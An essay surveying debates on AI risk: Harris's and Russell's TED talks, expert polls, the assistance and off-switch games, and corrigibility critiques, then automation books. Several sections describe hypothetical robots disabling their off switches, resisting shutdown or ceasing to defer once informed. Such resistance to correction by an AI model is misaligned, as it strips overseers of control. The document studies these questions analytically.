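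None of the three assumptions implies that a superintelligence would be dangerous, so Harris argued for the danger with an analogy to ants. People do not hate ants, but they destroy them without a qualm when they want to put up a building. The analogy correctly attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice, but it also assumes a conflict, since the builders and the ants want the same piece of ground. In the book, instrumental convergence is the reason to expect such conflicts between machines and people, and Harris left it out. He said that "the slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and people's could destroy humanity. Many slight divergences would be harmless, so he needed to explain which ones matter.

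### A million times faster

The most striking part of Harris's talk is a calculation. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so an AI no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT should think about a million times faster than they do. In one week it would do 20,000 years of intellectual work:

1 week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks, or about 19,200 years

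By the same reasoning, a company six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead. The multiplication is correct, but the step from the speed of circuits to the speed of thought is doubtful. If a machine needs a thousand consecutive circuit operations to do what a neuron does in one, its speed advantage falls from a factor of a million to a thousand. MIRI had used the same factor of a million in its reply to Ernest Davis, but only as a supposition.

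Intellectual work also involves more than thinking. If p is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s is how much faster the machine thinks, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

With s at one million, the result depends almost entirely on p.

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up | Work done in one week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2 weeks |
| 90% | 10 | 10 weeks |
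| 99% | 100 | About 2 years |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | About 19,200 years |

Pure mathematics is close to the bottom row. Testing a new drug is much nearer the top, because patients still take just as long to recover. A six-month lead could therefore be worth a year in one field and half a million years in another.

Harris admitted that he had no solution beyond recommending that more people think about the problem. He wanted "something like a Manhattan Project" to prevent an arms race and make AI serve people's interests. A year earlier, Sam Altman had also used the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but for a plan to build AI. Bostrom's talk named a problem that researchers could work on, whereas Harris gave viewers a reason to worry without directing them to any research.

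### Mars, plugs and diminishing returns

Harris said that AI researchers' attempts to reassure people frightened him most. He quoted one, without naming him, who had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The researcher was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who had made the comparison in 2015 when asked about AI turning evil.

Harris replied that a distant date for superintelligence proves nothing, because nobody knows how long it will take to make AI safe. If superintelligence is 50 years away, safety work that takes 5 years can wait 45 years, but work that takes 40 years can wait only 10. Harris was right that the date alone does not settle when to start, but he had no estimate of how long the work would take. Ng's comparison works better as a warning that early research may be wasted when nobody knows what the machines will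 be like. Bostrom had partly conceded this when he said that some of the work might have to wait.

Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, replied with a TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI* (2017), which has 2.9 million views on an undated copy of its page. According to Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, Booch argued that engineers want simple systems that carry out tasks, that people would teach any more advanced machine their own morals, and that they could always unplug it. His point about teaching morals is close to Bostrom's proposal, since both men expected machines to learn values rather than have them written in code, but they disagreed about whether this would happen without a special effort. Booch was right that people could unplug the machines of 2017, but Bostrom was talking about a machine that could foresee the attempt.

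Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Neither Bostrom nor Harris had predicted malevolence, so this did not answer either of them. Brooks made a better argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), this time against the fast takeoff, which was the weakest part of both talks. He argued that superintelligence would not arrive suddenly in a world otherwise like today's, because people would first have lived with many slightly less capable machines and adapted to them.

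Edward Moore Geist of Stanford drew a similar objection from the history of AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that could in principle solve any fully specified puzzle, and tried to make it improve itself. It was poor at practical problems, which are seldom fully specified. By the 1970s researchers had concluded that a program's power came mostly from its knowledge, not its method of reasoning. On that view, a machine could not become superintelligent just by rewriting its reasoning. Geist also argued that extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns. He thought human-level AI was possible but a sudden leap beyond it was unlikely.

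Language models are evidence for Geist's view that knowledge is important, because they get much of their ability from enormous quantities of text. But Geist was thinking of programs whose makers had to supply knowledge piece by piece. The need for knowledge became a much smaller obstacle once machines could learn it in training.

### Two polls of experts

In his talk, Bostrom cited a survey of "some of the world's leading A.I. experts" that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the four groups they invited: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

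They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance that such a system existed, and how likely it was that machines far better than every person at most professions would follow within 2 years or within 30. The last column below is the sum of the average probabilities that respondents gave to "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" effects on humanity.

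| Group | Answered | 50% chance by (median) | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
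| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

Bostrom reported the survey's dates fairly, as "2040 or 2050" depending on the group. But he described the machine as able to do "almost any job", a higher standard than the survey's "most human professions", and left out the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. He was also generous in calling the respondents "leading experts", since only 29 of the 170 came from the most-cited list, while 72 came from conferences for people committed to building general AI. He didn't mention that the most-cited group saw only a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, which gives little support to his suggestion that AI would quickly pass human level.

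People who thought the subject was misguided may have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, too few to show whether the refusals had skewed the results.

Respondents gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18 per cent. In the press, Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) misreported this average as a share of experts. An average of 18 per cent could mean that every expert saw an 18 per cent chance, or that 18 per cent of them were certain and the rest saw no chance.

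Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the sample unrepresentative and ran a poll of his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows answered, or 41 per cent. The shares correspond to these numbers of people:

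| Option | Share | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He combined the last two rows and said that 92.5 per cent of respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

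### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main point was that Etzioni had asked respondents for a date, not about a threat, and had assumed that anything more than 25 years away was no danger. Russell had taken part in the poll and had chosen "more than 25 years". They wrote that Etzioni's reasoning would also have people ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

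They also argued that the two polls agreed. The figures in Müller and Bostrom's survey support this. Half of the most cited authors who responded put the chance of human-level AI before 2050 at 50 per cent or less, and their median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was also 50 per cent. Someone with those views would naturally tell Etzioni in March 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, meaning after 2041. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either. He had written that the experts' medians gave too little weight to late arrival.

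Dafoe and Russell clearly won the argument over whether experts saw a threat, because Etzioni's poll could not support his headline. But Dafoe and Russell overstated Bostrom's evidence when they wrote that he had "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers". He had written to 100 and heard from 29. They also reported that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, but that majority may have been as few as 15 people.

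Etzioni's sample was better than Bostrom's because nearly three times as many eminent researchers answered, and a larger share of those asked responded. He also found that a quarter of the Fellows who responded thought superintelligence would never come, which Bostrom's audience had not heard. He was right that few experts considered it imminent, and many newspaper readers may not have known this.

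The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggested. In an interview for Carmichael's *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, Etzioni said the danger was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld, who later received one of the Future of Life Institute's grants, had written *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

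### The forecasts in late 2026

Etzioni's ten-year period ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, so the Fellows were right not to choose the first option. Only six of them chose the second, which covers the years up to 2041, but it no longer looks eccentric. The answer "never" has lost the most plausibility, because by December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, though they remained unreliable at much ordinary professional work.

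In 2016 Etzioni also cited as evidence a contest that offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test. No entry scored above 60 per cent. Three years later his own institute's program, Aristo, scored above 90 per cent. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later list of his warning signs, which includes self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. Language models have since passed many limited Turing tests, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but AI doctors are still tightly restricted.

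Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 to 2050 now looks reasonable, and possibly late. It is hard to say how close existing systems are to their definition, partly because Müller and Bostrom never specified what "most human professions" meant, which they later regretted. The respondents were less sure which approaches would contribute most. Cognitive science was chosen by 48 per cent, neural networks by 40 per cent, faster hardware by 37 per cent and large datasets by 36 per cent, and the last three together produced the language models.

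Researchers' forecasts did not move steadily towards earlier dates in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers polled in 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as in a 2016 survey. The 2,778 researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put even odds at 2047. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to that survey, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Thomas Dietterich objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. The objection has some force, but Etzioni's poll shows that researchers' views on extinction cannot be learned without asking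 about it.

### Famous commentators and their expertise

Newspapers gave more space to celebrities' views on AI than to surveys. Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates was more careful. As quoted in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), he expected AI to become a concern "a few decades" after machines had started doing many jobs. Before either TED talk appeared, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had tried to correct the common misreadings that human-level AI was imminent and that it would suddenly "wake up" and want to kill people. According to the article, human-level AI would probably arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but preparing for it would take decades.

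Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017, which she attributes to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms. *Superintelligence* and both talks came before the rise and could have contributed to it, but the delay makes them unlikely to be the main cause. The search would have missed warnings that did not use the phrase.

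In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos, a sociologist of technology, examined whether the people giving these warnings knew enough about AI. Galanos compiled a chronology of press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The speakers were what Galanos calls "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who comment on another. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended giving them a place in policymaking.

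This describes Hawking and Musk well. It also fits the survey, in which the two mainly technical groups gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 6 and 8 per cent, compared with 18 and 24 per cent in the other two. But a chronology can show only that a policy document followed or quoted a celebrity's warning, not that officials would otherwise have ignored the subject. A commentator's lack of expertise also does not make a borrowed argument wrong, and several of these commentators had borrowed theirs from people who knew AI.

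Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had written the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and two other physicists, but Hawking got most of the attention. Demis Hassabis had been discussing the danger since 2011. AI experts therefore seemed absent from the debate partly because they were missing from the headlines.

The description has fitted less well since 2023. That year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Hassabis. Bengio, who in 2015 had suggested that growing complexity might block progress in AI, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023. Galanos's later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, covers Hinton's role as a commentator on existential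 risk, which can't be explained by a lack of expertise.

Experts still disagree about the danger of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called fears about it "preposterously ridiculous", as The Living Library reports. All three did the work that made modern AI possible, so technical knowledge alone does not explain their different views. Hinton warned publicly of the danger in 2023, eight years after Bostrom's talk and a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

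## Stuart Russell's three principles and the mathematics behind them

In June 2016, Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley published the mathematics of a game in which a machine helps a person without knowing what the person wants. In November they applied the idea to switching a machine off. Russell (2017) presented both ideas to a general audience the following April in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. The papers state their conditions exactly, so it is easy to check what the talk left out.

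### A robot sent to fetch coffee

Russell imagined telling a robot to fetch coffee. The robot works out how it might fail, realises that somebody could switch it off, and disables its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It might also taser the other customers in Starbucks in case they get in the way. This is Omohundro's chess robot argument in a more familiar setting, and here too the robot resists being switched off only if nothing else in its goal counts against resisting.

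Russell blamed the practice of giving machines a definite objective in the first place. King Midas got exactly what he asked for and starved. Russell wanted to replace the usual definition of AI, as machines that pursue objectives, with three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, meaning whatever people would prefer their lives to be like.
2. The robot does not know what those values are.
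3. The robot learns about them mainly by observing human choices.

Russell said that a robot following the third principle would look for the motive behind people's bad behaviour instead of copying it, as the principle may seem to invite it to do. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the robot would help him send the children to school rather than learn to steal.

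### The assistance game

The principles correspond closely to a model that Russell and three co-authors had proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). The model builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. Russell had published on this technique since 1998, long before *Superintelligence*, which the 2016 paper cites only for the long-term importance of the problem.

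Inverse reinforcement learning alone has an obvious flaw. A robot that watches someone every morning could learn to want coffee for itself, when it ought to want the person to have coffee. The Berkeley group therefore defined a game for two players, later known as an assistance game, with these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
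- θ, a description of what the person wants, which the person knows and the robot does not.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward in state s when the person does a_H and the robot does a_R. Both players receive this same reward.
- P₀, the starting probabilities of states and of values of θ, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both try to maximize the total discounted reward.

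| Principle in the talk | Counterpart in the game |
| --- | --- |
| The robot's only objective is to realise human values | The robot's reward is the person's reward |
| The robot does not know those values | Only the person observes θ, and the robot starts with probabilities P₀ |
| Human choices reveal them | The robot revises its probabilities for θ after each human action |

The game gives the person a reason to teach the robot, which the talk did not mention. In the paper's example, a person and a robot make staples and paperclips. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would take this as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the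 person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulation in which a person steers a robot around a grid. An expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that square is. A teacher also visits other good squares. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots that had watched a teacher did better than robots that had watched an expert. A robot that assumes people always act in the most efficient way will misread people who are trying to teach it.

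### Why an uncertain robot leaves its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem of switching off a machine to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

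A rational person allows the action only if U is not negative. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which mathematicians write as max(0, U). Without the person's decision, the robot has to rely on the average, and gets E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The difference is:

gain from waiting = E[max(0, U)] − max(0, E[U])

This gain is never negative. Whatever the value of U, max(0, U) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

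Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by waiting, although nothing in its objective mentions obedience. It waits because the person has information that it lacks.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which comes to 6 − 10e. This beats acting only when e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

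| Robot's confidence that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

In this example, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. The last row shows the original coffee robot, which is certain that coffee is good. It therefore gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

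Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β at 10, the person would wrongly allow an action worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth −100 only about once in 22,000 times. This makes waiting safer than it would be with a constant error rate, but real people sometimes make their worst mistakes about important things.

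Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. The Berkeley group found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### What the audience heard

Russell said the robot's incentive to let people switch it off is "directly tied" to its uncertainty. But in the talk he treated the person as a perfect judge. His robot reasons that the human might switch it off, "but only if I'm doing something wrong".

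The condition came up only after the applause, when Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked why designers could not just program a robot to comply whenever anyone tried to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea, because a five-year-old on the way to preschool should not be able to switch off a self-driving car. He said a robot should be more willing to let someone switch it off the more rational that person is.

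Russell also told the audience that people are "provably better off" with such a machine than without it. He was right about the simple game. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the outcome is never worse than having the robot switched off, even if the robot's probabilities are wrong. But wrong probabilities can lead the robot not to wait. The talk did not mention that the robot's list of possible human values must include the true ones, or that in the game the robot can learn more only from the person's decision.

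The mathematics of the assistance game covers only one person, but in the talk Russell said that weighing the preferences of many people was probably the hardest part of the problem. He imagined a digital assistant that delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that its owner can get to an anniversary dinner, and a household robot that abandons its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need it more. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) criticised the field's concentration on one person and one machine. It added that preferences can be misinformed or unethical, so a machine that satisfies them perfectly may still do harm. In Gabriel and Ghazavi's view, people who live with a system need to agree on the principles it follows, which is a political task as well as a technical one.

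A similar criticism came partly from inside Russell's own centre. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) objected that AI safety researchers treated alignment largely as a problem for economic game theory and considered society mainly when humanity's survival was at stake. Russell's talk had at least told a mass audience about conflicts between people's interests, although the theorem he presented did not deal with them.

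### The Berkeley centre and Human Compatible

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and help researchers enter the field. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of AI. It also valued Russell as an effective communicator, so his public role was part of the case for funding his research.

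The planned topics included learning values from text and video, allowing for human inconsistency, and handling goals with vague terms such as "health". Besides his grant from the Future of Life Institute, Russell already had about $280,000 from an American defence research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal in 2021 that provided a further $11,955,246 over five years.

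Russell gave his TED talk eight months after the grant, so it could not have led to the centre's creation. *Superintelligence* is more likely to have contributed, because its reception had helped persuade Karnofsky to fund AI safety. Both Berkeley papers also acknowledge the Future of Life Institute, whose grant money came mostly from Musk. The book therefore probably helped this research get funded, but it did not supply the central technique. The assistance game replaced Bostrom's sealed envelope with a person whose actions are evidence of the goal, and defined that evidence precisely enough for the group to prove theorems about it.

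Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, three years after the papers. Like *Life 3.0*, it mostly reported a research programme that its author already led. It restates the three principles as guidance for developers, not rules to code into a robot, and treats the off switch more carefully than the talk did. In one example, a robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. As far as the robot knows, the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

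The book also adds a condition missing from the talk, that the machine must assign some probability, however small, to every logically possible set of human preferences. If it assigned zero probability to a set at the start, no amount of evidence could raise that probability.

### When the robot has the wrong model

That condition is hard to meet, because designers can make mistakes they do not know about. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a study that MIRI supported. An action is worth 2 − 52θ, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error, a plus sign instead of the minus, and calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is uncertain, as Russell recommends, but both values it calculates are positive, so it carries on when the person orders it to shut down.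 This loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the rest of the game.

Carey then considered a robot with a built-in rule to shut down on command. This rule makes the game worth playing again, as long as the robot cannot avoid situations in which someone could give the command. A faulty robot will avoid them if it can. Carey concluded that safety should depend on one small component that engineers can check, rather than on getting every probability and reward in the system right.

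Russell and his colleagues had themselves studied robots with wrong models of human preferences. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-authored, simulated a robot that receives a series of orders from an imperfect person. If the robot's model leaves out things the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often. If the model includes irrelevant extras, it obeys more often. They therefore advised designers to make models too complicated rather than too simple, and to err on the side of obedience. They also pointed out that a robot using one common method of estimating preferences should almost always follow its first order, so a refusal at that point is a warning that its model is probably missing something.

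In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) showed how small the margin can be even without a programming error. Suppose Alice's robot now estimates that the hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. If the chance that Alice gives the wrong answer or the robot mishears her is more than about 1.2 per cent, the robot does better by not asking. Not asking is sensible if the robot's starting probabilities are reasonable. But Russell wanted robots to defer because people cannot write down the right reward function, and Neth thinks the right starting probabilities are presumably just as hard to write down.

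### When the robot no longer needs to ask

Even a robot with a good model will defer less as it learns. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot ended up following only the orders that were really best for the person. They saw this as an advantage, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders.

MIRI regarded this as a fatal weakness and called it the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had already noticed part of the problem. They wrote that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide. In the example with +10 and −10, a robot that can discover U for itself gets 6 on average, but only 5 if it waits for someone who errs 10 per cent of the time.

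The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to keep people around and ask them. Once they tell it the colour is red, it no longer has that reason.

Russell sent several replies, which the essay prints:

- The paperclip example works only if the machine starts out giving zero probability to everything people actually want. A well-designed machine would start with weak assumptions and gradually converge on the truth.
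- If the machine ends up slightly wrong but still achieves 99.9 per cent of what is possible, people will be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.
- A machine that keeps observing may still use scarce resources or block a railway line. It therefore has a reason to ask permission unless its observation is guaranteed to be harmless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop deferring once further evidence was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. He also expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. A machine with such a rule would not let people use the off switch, and a perfect rule would make the switch unnecessary.

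The dispute depends on whether a machine can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will correct. In his 99.9 per cent estimate, Russell assumes that a small mistake in describing human values leads to a small loss, and Yudkowsky denies this. Neither proved his view. But Yudkowsky had the better argument about the off switch, because the theorem covers the case where the designers have made no mistake, and people most need the switch when the designers have made one.

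Later proofs have made the conditions more explicit. *Human Control* (2023) proves that the machine in an assistance game will shut down properly if certain conditions hold, including that the person never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what the person has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward for an agent to maximise can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every situation the proof covers, including situations where the agent can tamper with its own rewards.

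### From games to working assistants

The first assistance games were tiny because the computation needed to solve them grows so quickly with their size. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that reduced this computation exponentially and no longer required the person to be perfectly rational.

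In 2025 a Berkeley team that included Russell and Anca Dragan went much further with AssistanceZero, an assistant for the building game Minecraft. The assistant had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures a player wanted. It used a neural network to predict the player's actions and goals, and a planning method from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. With its help, players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings. This supports another of Russell's replies to Yudkowsky, that developers could combine deep learning with more traditional programming. But Minecraft has a fixed set of blocks, and the researchers could define every possible goal in advance, which nobody can do for ordinary life.

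According to its *Our Research*, CHAI still aims at "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". The companies that build the leading language models have adopted those principles only in part. They follow the third by training their models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and they follow the first indirectly, by having the models maximize a score that stands in for what people want.

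The second principle is largely missing. Developers turn the human judgements into a reward and train the model to earn as much of it as possible, but the model keeps no explicit list of what its user might want, with a probability for each item. It may ask a clarifying question because training encouraged such questions, not because it calculated that asking was worth 18 and acting 10. Programming assistants often ask permission before running a risky command, much as the robot in the off-switch game proposes an action and waits. Usually, however, developers have written that pause into the surrounding software, so it is closer to Carey's built-in shutdown rule than to Russell's robot, which was supposed to wait because it was unsure.

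## Books about automation and jobs

Several popular books and talks of the period dealt with job losses from automation rather than the control problem. Such losses can occur even when a machine does exactly what its owner wants. Automation's effect on jobs came first on the 2015 list of research priorities, but technical AI safety researchers hardly worked on it.

### Bounty and spread

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that computers were multiplying mental power as the steam engine had multiplied muscle power. They expected people to be much better off overall, which they called the "bounty", but they also expected wider gaps in income and wealth, the "spread". In their view, workers with unusual skills or a suitable education had better prospects than ever, while those with only ordinary skills had worse ones.

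Brynjolfsson and McAfee were confident in the technology partly because it had surprised them. In 2004, when Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published a book on which jobs people would keep, experts expected driving to be one of them. In 2012, Brynjolfsson and McAfee rode in a Google car as it drove itself down a Californian highway.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised people to race with machines, not against them. In a conversation published by Brookings (2022), Brynjolfsson traced the distinction between technology that replaces people and technology that augments them to the pair's earlier book, *Race Against the Machine*. Their favourite example was chess, in which a person working with a computer could beat the best computer, though no person could do so alone. The example is now out of date, because people add little to the strongest chess programs.

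For people whom the machines left behind, Brynjolfsson and McAfee preferred a negative income tax to a basic income, because it rewards work. In an example from the economist Milton Friedman, a family pays no tax on an income of $3,000. If it earns less, the government pays it half the difference:

payment = 0.5 × ($3,000 − earnings)

In Brynjolfsson and McAfee's example, a family with no earnings receives $1,500, and a family that earns $2,000 receives $500, for a total of $2,500. The scheme does reward work, but earning $2,000 leaves the family only $1,000 better off. Each dollar earned therefore adds 50 cents to the family's income, not $1.50 as they wrote.

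Both men had spoken at TED in 2013, before the book came out. Brynjolfsson (2013), in *The key to growth?*, recommended treating computers as teammates. McAfee, in *What will future jobs look like?*, forecast "fewer and fewer things that look like jobs". He described two typical Americans: Ted, a graduate professional, and Bill, a clerk or labourer. In 1960 both probably had full-time jobs. Since then Ted has kept his, while Bill has often dropped out of work and is more likely to have an unhappy marriage or go to prison. McAfee connected this with automation, but a fifty-year trend does not separate the effect of computers from the effects of other changes. For the longer term he suggested considering a guaranteed minimum income.

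McAfee also told his audience that he would start worrying about machines rising up against people "the day my computer becomes aware of my printer". *Superintelligence* had not come out yet, so the joke was aimed at films, but it presented loss of control as a silly worry beside the serious one of unemployment.

### Horses and bank tellers

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, made a darker forecast in *Rise of the Robots*, which won the 2015 Financial Times and McKinsey business book award. He condensed the argument into a TED talk, *How we'll earn money in a future without jobs* (Ford, 2017), which has had more than 3.1 million views.

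Ford began by admitting that earlier alarms had been false. In 1964 a group that included two Nobel laureates warned President Johnson that automation would put millions of people out of work, but it did not. Horses lost their work to cars and tractors, while people have always found new work because they can learn. Ford argued that machines were now learning too. He cited DeepMind's victory at Go, a game whose best players often cannot explain their moves, as an example of a skill he would have guessed was safe from automation. He estimated that "roughly half the jobs in the economy" were predictable enough for machine learning, and expected the share to grow.

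The comparison with horses depends on a condition that Ford did not state. Horses lost their place when their work became worth less than their feed. People would end up in the same position only if machines could do nearly everything employers pay for, at a cost below what a person needs to live on, so being better than people at many tasks would not be enough.

Ford also argued that an economy without jobs may run out of customers, because jobs give people the money to buy what companies make. He proposed a basic income, with higher payments for people who finish school to give teenagers a reason not to drop out. In the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs* (2015), he described the sum as enough to survive on, but not so generous that people "just sit around and do nothing".

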